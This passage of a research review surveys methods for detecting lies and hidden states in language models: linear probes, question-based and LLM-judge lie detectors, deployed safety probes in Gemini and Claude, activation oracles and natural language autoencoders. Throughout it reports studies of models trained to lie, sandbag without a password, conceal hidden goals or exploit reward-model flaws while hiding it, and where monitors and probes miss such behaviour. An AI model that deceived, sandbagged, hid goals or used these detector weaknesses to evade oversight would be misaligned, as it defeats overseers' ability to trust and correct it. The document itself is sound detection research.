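| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat the random directions on Llama and Mistral, narrowly beat them on Qwen, and did not beat them on Gemma. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, too few to support a conclusion. The comparison also shows that directions with no connection to lying can match the persona direction's AUROC of 0.72 on Llama.

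Although the replies are worded identically, the questions differ, so a direction could still respond to the subject of the question. The questions that the researchers used to build the knowledge direction also differed in more than whether the model knew the answers, since a classifier that saw only their text could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. When the researchers used more closely matched questions, that figure fell to 86%, and they got nearly the same direction. On Llama, an ordinary probe at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.779, about as good as the knowledge direction.

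They also tested organisms that know the user's gender and deny it. On the Llama organism, the knowledge direction scored 0.861, above the 0.824 it had to beat. When they ran the same transcripts through the original Llama, which has no such secret, the score fell to 0.629. This suggests that most of the signal came from the organism's own state rather than the text. But on the Mistral organism, the knowledge direction scored only 0.440, which is worse than guessing.

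The researchers then tested a detector that added the knowledge direction to a persona direction, using data from an outside competition, Aletheia's Quest. On the eight datasets they could use, it averaged 0.657 and would have placed 16th of 30. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth. The leading entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* notes that many of the competition's lies concerned facts that someone could check without understanding the model's goals. EleutherAI expects such checks to become less effective as models make more judgement calls about evidence, especially when the judge is weaker than the model it is judging.

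## Detectors that read only text, and probes in deployed systems

On the trained model organisms, asking the model about its own last answer worked about as well as FAR.AI's probes. To judge what a probe adds, we therefore need to know how well a detector could do from the text alone. Companies that monitor live traffic also have to consider cost, because a good text-only detector usually requires running a second language model.

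### Asking unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, started from the hunch that a model which has just lied will answer later questions differently from one that has been honest. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take a conversation that ends with the suspect statement.
2. Add one yes-or-no question from a fixed list of 48, and record which answer the model favours.
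3. Reset the conversation to the suspect statement and ask the next question, so that the answers don't influence one another.
4. Write the 48 answers as ones and zeros, multiply each by a fitted weight, and add them up.
5. Convert the total into a probability of lying with the logistic function.

The calculation is the same as a linear probe's, but its inputs are answers instead of activations. The 48 questions are the same whatever the suspect statement was about. Of these, 24 are about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?") and 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"). The other 14 have no right answer, including one in an invented language.

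The method can work even if the model denies having lied. In a comment titled *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, one of the paper's authors reports asking models whether their previous statement was accurate. The lying model said "yes" 73% of the time and the honest one 95%. A "no" therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by 27/5, or 5.4. A "yes" multiplies them by 73/95, or about 0.77, which is weaker evidence of honesty than the comment suggests, but ten independent answers of that strength would cut the odds of a lie by a factor of about 14.

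Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the detector's weights on answers from GPT-3.5, which they had told either to lie or to answer truthfully. Its average AUROC was above 0.99 on topics left out of the training data. The researchers then applied the detector to other kinds of lie and other models without refitting it.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 lies to reach a goal, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog | 0.76 |
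| GPT-3.5 agrees with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |

Using the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of its bare answers raised the score from 0.42 to 0.74. Some of the tests still needed a different threshold, and finding it requires labelled lies.

The detector seems to measure whether the model is currently disposed to lie, rather than whether it has lied. Its score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. It gave false alarms when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet said anything false, and it missed lies by models that were later told to be truthful. The score also stayed low when the researchers inserted wrong answers into an honest model's responses. The detector could therefore easily miss an isolated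 lie in an otherwise honest conversation.

The method performs much worse on newer models. Its median AUROC was 0.62 on the UK AI Security Institute's model organisms, and EleutherAI reports that it averaged 0.567 in the Aletheia's Quest competition. Its earlier success may have depended on how 2023 models behaved after they began lying.

### Language models as judges

A more common text-only detector is a language model that reads the transcript and rates how likely it is to contain a lie. The wording and order of the instructions matter a great deal. The competition's ready-made judge averaged an AUROC of 0.758. EleutherAI's team raised this to 0.926 with a judge of only 9 billion parameters by splitting the task up:

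1. Hide the suspect's final reply and have the judge answer the user's question itself.
2. Have the judge rewrite the suspect's reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without persona or hedging.
3. Ask the judge whether the reply is (A) honest or (B) deceptive, then ask again with the options swapped, to cancel any preference for the first one.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained judges on lies that open models had written. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the trained judges barely beat judges that had only been given instructions, and larger untrained judges often did better. Judges therefore have some of the same trouble as probes in generalizing to new kinds of lie.

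The model suspected of lying can also judge whether it lied. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five kinds of lie by Claude models. In two of them, ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied because of its role or gave wrong answers to users who seemed to want to cause harm. The other three used models trained to do badly at maths without a password, to deny following encrypted instructions, or to conceal a hidden goal. Detectors were not allowed to use labelled examples from these settings, because an overseer wouldn't have any for the lies that matter most.

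Each model read its own transcript in a fresh conversation and rated whether it contained anything false. The average AUROC was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 after the researchers trained the models on unrelated data to confess to deception. Even the models trained to lie often identified their falsehoods when these were quoted back to them. However, the researchers hadn't trained them to keep up a lie in every context, and a model that kept up its lies this way would defeat the method.

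These scores may be too high. A Claude model produced the labels in four of the five settings, and any mistake it shared with the detector would have counted as a correct answer. In three of those four settings, the labeller's prompt was nearly the same as the detector's, apart from some added background facts. In the role-playing setting, the labeller and the detector were both Claude Sonnet 3.7.

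Letting the judge also read the suspect's chain of thought helped only slightly. In the three settings that allowed written reasoning, adding it raised the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.96 for role-play, from 0.80 to 0.84 for encrypted instructions, and from 0.64 to 0.66 for the password. Reasoning helps a judge when the model writes down what it believes, as the institute's organisms did, but a model may not do so.

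### What a judge's verdict can support

An EleutherAI experiment shows how a judge can correctly identify a lie without learning anything about the model it is judging. The team picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it got wrong every time. After each question they placed the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a false denial in the first group and an honest one in the second.

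Judges from three model families still separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The team then found that whether a judge model could answer the question correctly predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, without using the reply at all. When the team compared only questions that a judge could answer, or only those it could not, the judges did no better than chance. They apparently used their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's, which works because models learn from much the same text. The judges were also at chance when the denials concerned the model itself and had no outside answer.

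So a detector that reads only text can at most infer a model's belief from its behaviour, and sometimes it infers the belief from the question alone. This inference can be good, just as a listener can safely conclude that somebody who says the sky is green is lying, without looking inside their head. But it fails in the cases auditors care about most, where the belief concerns the model's own goals or something the detector never learned.

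The judge is itself an opaque language model, so the reasons it gives may not reflect its own computation, let alone the suspect's. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that text-only monitoring has structural limits and that examining a model's internals is more promising. EleutherAI also doubts that anyone can detect lies robustly from text alone, even though its own judge did so well. Neither position establishes whether existing probes do any better.

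### Measuring what activations add

A probe's own score is a poor guide to whether adding it to a text-only monitor will help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 80 of 100 lies. Probe A catches 78, all of which the monitor also catches. Probe B catches 40, including 12 that the monitor misses. Adding Probe A would catch no additional lies, despite its higher score. Adding Probe B would raise the total to 92, minus any lies missed after tightening the thresholds to keep false alarms no higher than with the monitor alone.

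Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed rating deception probes by how much they improve monitoring. They tested the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose AUROCs of 0.96 and above don't show how much deception a careful reader of the transcripts would have caught. They compared a capable text-only monitor with and without the probes, on several datasets and with several ways of combining token scores into a single score. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), the comparison confirmed significant limitations of these probes, including spurious correlations.

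The gain from using internals also depends on how much work went into the text-only detector. EleutherAI's best entry with access to internals averaged 0.945, which is 0.187 above the competition's ready-made judge but only 0.019 above the team's own judge on the same data. Comparing it only with the ready-made judge would have made the gain look about ten times as large.

Even the 0.019 overstates what activations contributed, because the competition counted output probabilities as internal access. The entry gave equal weight to the text-only judge and to the probabilities the suspect gave to "yes" and "no" when asked about its own reply. It used a linear probe only when the suspect had used tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. In one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the extra signals lowered the result from 0.923 to 0.905. The competition's three ready-made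 probes averaged between 0.565 and 0.644.

At Anthropic, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about probes. They trained probes for Claude Haiku 3.5 on the pairs of honest and deceptive instructions described earlier and tested them on role-play. With settings close to those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.696, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The best result, 0.816, came from reading only the last token. The probes transferred poorly to the model with the hidden goal, and adding the question "did you lie?" didn't help overall. The researchers then gave up on probes, so there is no average across the five settings to compare with the 0.82 from self-judging.

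They caution that more work might have produced better probes, and one of their results supports this. In Haiku 3.5 they found a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to mark the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A detector built on this feature made no mistakes on the wrong answers given to harmful users, outperforming every other method in that setting. But choosing the feature required knowing that the lies would be wrong multiple-choice answers. Activations can hold a very clear signal, but it is hard to know which signal to read without knowing what form the lie will take. Wang and colleagues add that probes have already been useful in audits of frontier models, and that honesty may be harder to probe than other concepts.

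### Probes on requests to Gemini

Developers have had more success detecting requests for dangerous help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes these activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as having a language model read the prompt.

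In the hardest test, the researchers hid attack requests in prompts padded with code to as many as a million tokens, and measured how often each detector missed the requests. They also measured false alarms on ordinary prompts, both short and padded.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
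| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging token scores fails when a suspicious request is a tiny part of a long prompt. If the request's 50 tokens score 10 and the other 899,950 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. An attention probe computes a weighted average and can give more weight to the suspicious tokens, but the other tokens still far outnumber them.

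Taking the highest score instead solves this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing such a token, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose to average the scores over every stretch of ten tokens and take the highest average, so one odd token rarely triggers a flag. This method needed only short prompts for training. Training on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources.

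The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 14% and 21% respectively. But it flagged 14% of legitimate short questions about security, while the probe flagged 7%.

The researchers compared the probes and language models overall using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In their main table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an error of 2.04%, lower than the 2.50% for a probe that they say outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere they call the performance comparable, which fits these figures better.

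In the most useful arrangement, the probe classifies the prompts it scores very high or very low and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either detector alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the improvement in accuracy.

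### Probes on exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's system watches the reply as well as the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token and looks for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The final score for these exchanges is

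final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so the probe keeps slightly more than half the say.

The probe has to judge a reply before the reply is complete, although its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Harmful and harmless exchanges often open with the same words, and an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that harmless opening. The researchers therefore weighted each position t in the loss by

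wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the probe's score there, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions s. In an exchange with just two positions, scored −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.002 and 0.998. The probe can then call the opening harmless without penalty, while a confident false alarm costs it a great deal.

For one month from December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic in a "shadow deployment". The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so false alarms affected at most one query in 2,000. The system cost about one-fortieth as much as having a language model check every exchange, and about one-eighth as much as a two-stage system whose first stage was a small language model.

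The probe reduced the compute the system needed, but it isn't responsible for the low refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported, but their table lists a lower rate, 0.036%, for the two-stage system without a probe. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

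People paid to break the system spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of classifiers. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to show how much safer the new system is.

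This work also contains the best evidence so far that reading activations improves detection beyond reading text alone. On about 7,000 attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe combined with the Haiku classifier let through fewer harmful replies than either alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier shared fewer failures. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably didn't inflate the gain by much.

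The probe in this test used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifier was a smaller Haiku model. The gain may therefore come from having a larger model process the text rather than from access to the model that wrote the reply. Combining the Haiku classifier with a text classifier built on Sonnet 4 would help show which explanation is right. The researchers also cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover the very long inputs where the simpler probes failed on Gemini.

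### Screening and explanation

Both companies use probes for screening, which requires a measured error rate. Developers can measure it because experts can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. Nobody needs to understand the detector to do this. One of the best probes for Gemini came from AlphaEvolve, a program that searches automatically for better algorithms, and its errors are as easy to count as a linear probe's. But developers have to count errors separately for each kind of traffic. One probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, which an average over short prompts would not have shown.

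The count also needs repeating whenever the model changes. A text classifier can still be used on a new model's replies, but a probe's weights are fitted to one particular model's activations. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less reliable, although *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that such training reduced deception under some conditions.

A probe's error rate can't establish that it faithfully explains the model. The Gemini probe reads Gemini's activations on a prompt before Gemini replies. If the probe flags the prompt and Gemini then refuses, the flag doesn't show that whatever the probe detected caused the refusal. To show that, researchers would have to edit those activations and see whether Gemini complied. Anthropic's probe has a similar limitation because, in the researchers' analysis, it was trained on another Claude model's classifications of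 the exchanges. Its accuracy shows that Claude's activations can be used to predict that classifier's verdict, which is enough for a filter but doesn't show whether Claude itself treated the exchange as dangerous.

Lie detection is meant to screen a model's replies, but researchers lack the means to measure its success. Wang and colleagues ran their text-only detectors on Claude's replies to ordinary requests, and most flagged around 5%. At that rate, a million replies would leave about 50,000 to investigate. The researchers read some of the flagged replies and found real inaccuracies, which count as lies under their definition if the model could recognise them as false. They couldn't tell how many of the flags were mistakes, so they couldn't report a false alarm rate.

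## Explanations written by a second language model

A probe tests for one concept, which somebody has to choose before training it, so probes are poorly suited to explaining unexpected behavior. For example, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and there was no obvious concept to probe for. A description of the activations in words would be more useful here, and a second language model can write one. But that model is about as opaque as the one it describes, so the objection to adding a second black box fully applies.

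### How an activation oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and Costarelli and colleagues built similar "meta-models" in the same year. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a wider mix of training tasks and called the result an activation oracle. It works like this:

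1. Run the subject model on a text and save its activations at one layer, for one token or for many.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Early in the oracle's own computation, add each saved activation to the oracle's activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle's remaining layers run, and read the answer it writes.

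If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the addition in step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Take h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (4, 6). Scaled to length 5, v becomes about (2.8, 4.2), so h′ is about (5.8, 8.2). A saved activation of (2, 3) gives exactly the same h′ because it points the same way, so the oracle has no information about an activation's length. The toy lie probe from earlier does depend on length. It scores (4, 6) at 2.5 and (2, 3) at −1, and so labels one a lie and the other honest.

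The oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or just after the position the activations came from. In the rest, it answered questions about a system prompt it couldn't see, or yes-or-no questions about a text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. They then used the oracle, without further training, on versions of the subject model that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something.

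| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word that a model hints at but never says | 21% | 4%, best earlier method that reads activations |
| Report an instruction that the model received in encoded form | 59% | 52%, best earlier method that reads activations |
| Identify the kind of bad advice a model has learned to give | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, a method tuned for this task |
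| State a fictional person's favourite food, sport and so on, given only the name | 14% | 5%, the same model without oracle training |

On the bad-advice task, a score of 2 means that an auditing program using the oracle named the right field, such as risky financial advice. The last row covers the open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training tasks made no clear difference for that model.

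The oracle also beat earlier activation-based methods at revealing what a model had learned about its user's gender. Text-only methods were stronger baselines. The best of them had the model continue a user message beginning "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat it on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

Training an oracle adds further uncertainty. One trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% on the gender task at its best learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) and 65% at the next best. Training on the full mixture made the results less sensitive to such choices. But the finished oracle was still wrong about the secret word roughly four times in five, and it often gave an answer anyway because its training had not taught it to express doubt.

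### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose an oracle receives a subject model's activations from the words "The capital of Australia is" and is asked which city the subject model represents. If the oracle answers "Canberra", the subject model may have represented Canberra. But the oracle could also have recovered the words from the activations and supplied the city from its own training, in which case it would answer "Canberra" even if the subject model represented Sydney as the capital.

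In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods reveal privileged information, meaning information that one can get from a model's internal states but not from its text. They first compared the LatentQA method with an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text but no activations, using six sets of questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 0.64. On Ministral 8B, the text-only copy averaged 0.68 and LatentQA averaged 0.61.

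They then trained a separate model to turn Llama's activations back into text, and gave only the recovered text to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64. So high scores on these questions are not evidence that an explainer reports anything beyond the input.

A better test needs facts that the subject has learned but the explainer has not. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and fine-tuned the subject on the texts. When people's attributes fitted the stereotypes of their names, the LatentQA explainer gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the explainer's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the subject had learned. When they used invented countries and foods, the explainer never answered correctly.

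They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the explainer but not to the subject. The explainer's answers still matched those facts 27% of the time, averaged over six attributes, compared with 24% when both models had been taught them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains part of both figures, but a faithful explainer should have done clearly better when the subject had also been taught the facts.

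Another possible explanation for the failures is that the activations at a person's name hold little information about that person's favourite food. A linear probe on the subject model that had learned the facts averaged only 25%, no better than the explainer. Karvonen and colleagues also found their own fine-tuned subject models erratic. The models answered open questions about the people correctly over 80% of the time but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The explainer's bias towards stereotypes is harder to excuse, because it gave confident answers that contradicted what the subject model had learned.

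The oracle's 14% comes from a version of the shuffled test, so wider training seems to let it recover some facts that neither the text nor stereotypes could supply. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which points the same way, fine-tuned models to describe their internal features and to predict what happens when someone edits an activation or removes part of the input. Explainers that more closely resembled the subject explained its features better, a pattern that general knowledge alone would not obviously produce.

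### Oracles on ordinary reasoning

The hidden-behaviour tests rely on fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning may leave an unusually strong signal in the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the published oracles mostly on ordinary Qwen models. The oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". A language model grader classed 49.4% of the responses as vague or generic. Other responses were invented. For example, on a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

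Their most informative experiment kept the words fixed and varied the information given to the model. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning. They then inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about the incomplete problems and asked the oracle whether information was missing.

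| Situation | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete problem, model's own words | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, words copied from the complete one | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle's answer was the same in 53 of 54 cases, and it never named the missing fact. A "yes" in the second row raises the odds that something is missing by a factor of only 1.3 (78/59), and a "yes" in the third row provides no information. It would help to know whether a probe could separate the same activations. If it couldn't, the phrases may have been too short to carry the difference.

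Jakkli and colleagues did train a probe for another task, detecting when the model had changed its answer to please the user. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 and the oracle's was at most 0.60. But they scored the probe on its training examples, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. They also asked the oracle to explain why the model was about to say "Wait" and reconsider. About 10% of its answers were specific and correct, which fell to about 5% after they removed cases a reader could have solved from the preceding text. When they edited the earlier reasoning in 15 examples, the oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight, each time by repeating a word that came just before the activations it received.

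On topics that the Chinese government censors, the oracle produced suppressed facts more readily with no activations than with real ones. It was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and had the facts in its own weights.

In one result that favours the oracle, Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector to the subject model's activations. The vector was so weak that the text barely changed, and a language model reading the text noticed nothing. The oracle detected the shift, so it had access to something that wasn't in the words. However, a vector that researchers add deliberately may be easier to detect than a model's own uncertainty.

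Several projects have since tried to improve oracles. *Building better activation oracles* changes the conversational training data to reduce hallucination and vagueness. *Reading between the layers* gives the oracle activations from several layers at once. In preliminary results, this improved performance on unfamiliar classification tasks by up to 7% with three layers and 11% with six. Neither change is designed to show where an answer came from. A more specific answer is easier to check, but it may still come from nearby text.

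*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes an encoder trained to compress activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder trained to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. This partly addresses the criticism, because users can check whether the list supports the answer, and because the system is trained to predict what the model will do, whereas an oracle is trained mostly to recover its input. But the decoder is still a language model, so it can fill gaps with its own knowledge.

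### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting ones. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. At Anthropic, they used two copies of the subject model. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other sees only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

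fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always returning the mean. The Claude versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that the description is faithful, because the score can be high even when the part that matters is missing. For example, activations might have two entries, where the topic sets the first to 10 or −10 and honesty sets the second to 1 or −1. A description that gives the topic but omits honesty leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total of 101, so it explains 99% of the variance.

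The pair could also develop a private code, since training doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes based on wording or order. A code based on subject matter, such as mentioning a king whenever the model lies, could survive all these changes.

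The clearest evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions is that the rate of false statements about the input text stayed roughly flat as reconstructions improved. One description of a passage on Korean history cited a source that the passage never mentioned. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. All these checks concern claims about the input text, so they don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model was thinking.

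Before the reconstruction training, the explainer learned to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given only the text and told to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. The explainer therefore began by producing plausible guesses, and later training improved them only as far as doing so helped rebuild the activation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead trains the subject model to keep chosen words readable in its activations. On a small model, newly trained probes detected the chosen words with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control. In one run with 512 words, the built-in reader achieved a low training loss by always outputting "absent", and only an independent probe showed that the training had made none of the words readable. Similarly, a low reconstruction loss for two modules trained together needs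 confirmation from outside the pair.

### From description to experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did look for outside confirmation. For the model that switched languages, the descriptions suggested that it had taken an English-speaking user for a Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. The descriptions had led to a hypothesis that the training data supported, even if many of their sentences were false.

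The researchers can also edit an activation by changing its written description. They rebuild an activation from each version of the description and add the difference to the subject model's activation. In one test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every mention of a rabbit to a mouse and adjusted the related words to match. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme. The edit worked cleanly only about half the time, and it might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

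Another test avoids that objection. A system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random vector. The edit didn't favour any particular number, so the result supports the claim that the description contained information the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

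The same method produced evidence that Opus 4.6's internal states often reflect a suspicion of being tested that does not appear in its output. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model's output never mentioned a suspicion. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. This rule is sensitive to rare errors, because one false mention per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts.

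Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. But the explainer is a copy of Claude and might recognise a benchmark question from its content, so changing the text doesn't settle whether the subject suspected it was being tested. Adding an "evaluation" vector to the subject's activations raised the rate, and subtracting the vector lowered it, which is better evidence that the descriptions respond to the subject's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the rate as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

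The explainer's own knowledge also complicates their audit result. The audited model, a Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It exploited those flaws and concealed that it did so. An auditing agent with access to the descriptions could find the cause of this behavior without seeing any training data. But the explainer had started as a copy of the audited model, with the same documents in its weights, so it may have supplied the idea from its own knowledge. However, explainers trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations made a difference. The discovery is useful to an auditor either way, but the description is faithful only if its information came from the activations.

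Training an oracle on the model being audited can also make the oracle less reliable. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles fine-tuned on a model that hid a concept became worse at recovering that concept, for all five concepts tested, though they could still recover others. An auditor who found nothing with such an oracle would therefore have little evidence that the model was hiding nothing.

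### Oracles and linear probes

An oracle can answer questions that nobody thought of during its training, without new labelled examples for each concept. But it is slower than a linear probe, which computes only one weighted sum per activation. Anthropic's explainer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

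The larger difference is in how well users can measure the errors. A probe computes the same function every time, so its users can measure an error rate for each kind of conversation. Users can ask an oracle a new question every time, and an error rate for "Is the assistant lying?" doesn't carry over to "Does the assistant expect a test?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering oracles from their explainers and found that even simple changes of phrasing moved scores by about 10% in either direction. A question also suggests an answer, so a description that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

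Users can avoid this problem by fixing the wording of each question in advance and testing it on labelled cases. The oracle then becomes an ordinary classifier with a measurable error rate, but it needs labels for each question, much as a probe needs them for each concept.

### Checks on an oracle's claim

Some tests can show whether a particular kind of answer depends on the subject's state:

- Ask about something that the subject knows and the text doesn't contain, and confirm that an ordinary copy of the oracle's base model can't answer from the text.
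- Run the oracle with no activations, and with activations from a different conversation. If it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with the right activations and 30 with the wrong ones, the right activations account for only 10 of the correct answers.
- Keep the words the same and change the model or its knowledge, as *Telling FIBS* did for probes.
- Use the oracle's claim to predict what an edit to the subject's activations will do, and compare the effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

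Activations from another conversation are a fairer control than random numbers. A random vector may produce nonsense simply because it is unlike anything in the oracle's training, so better results with the real activations are weak evidence that the oracle uses the information in them. Researchers should also use a probe to check that the activations contain the information. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the oracle failed to use the subject model's activations or the information was missing from them.

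Claims about a hidden intention usually can't be checked against a known answer, which makes interventions especially important. An intervention can only test a claim that is specific enough to make a prediction. For example, researchers can test "the model expects even numbers to earn a reward" by reversing that expectation and checking whether the predicted change occurs. They couldn't show that "the model is uncertain about its calculations" is wrong, because it predicts almost nothing.
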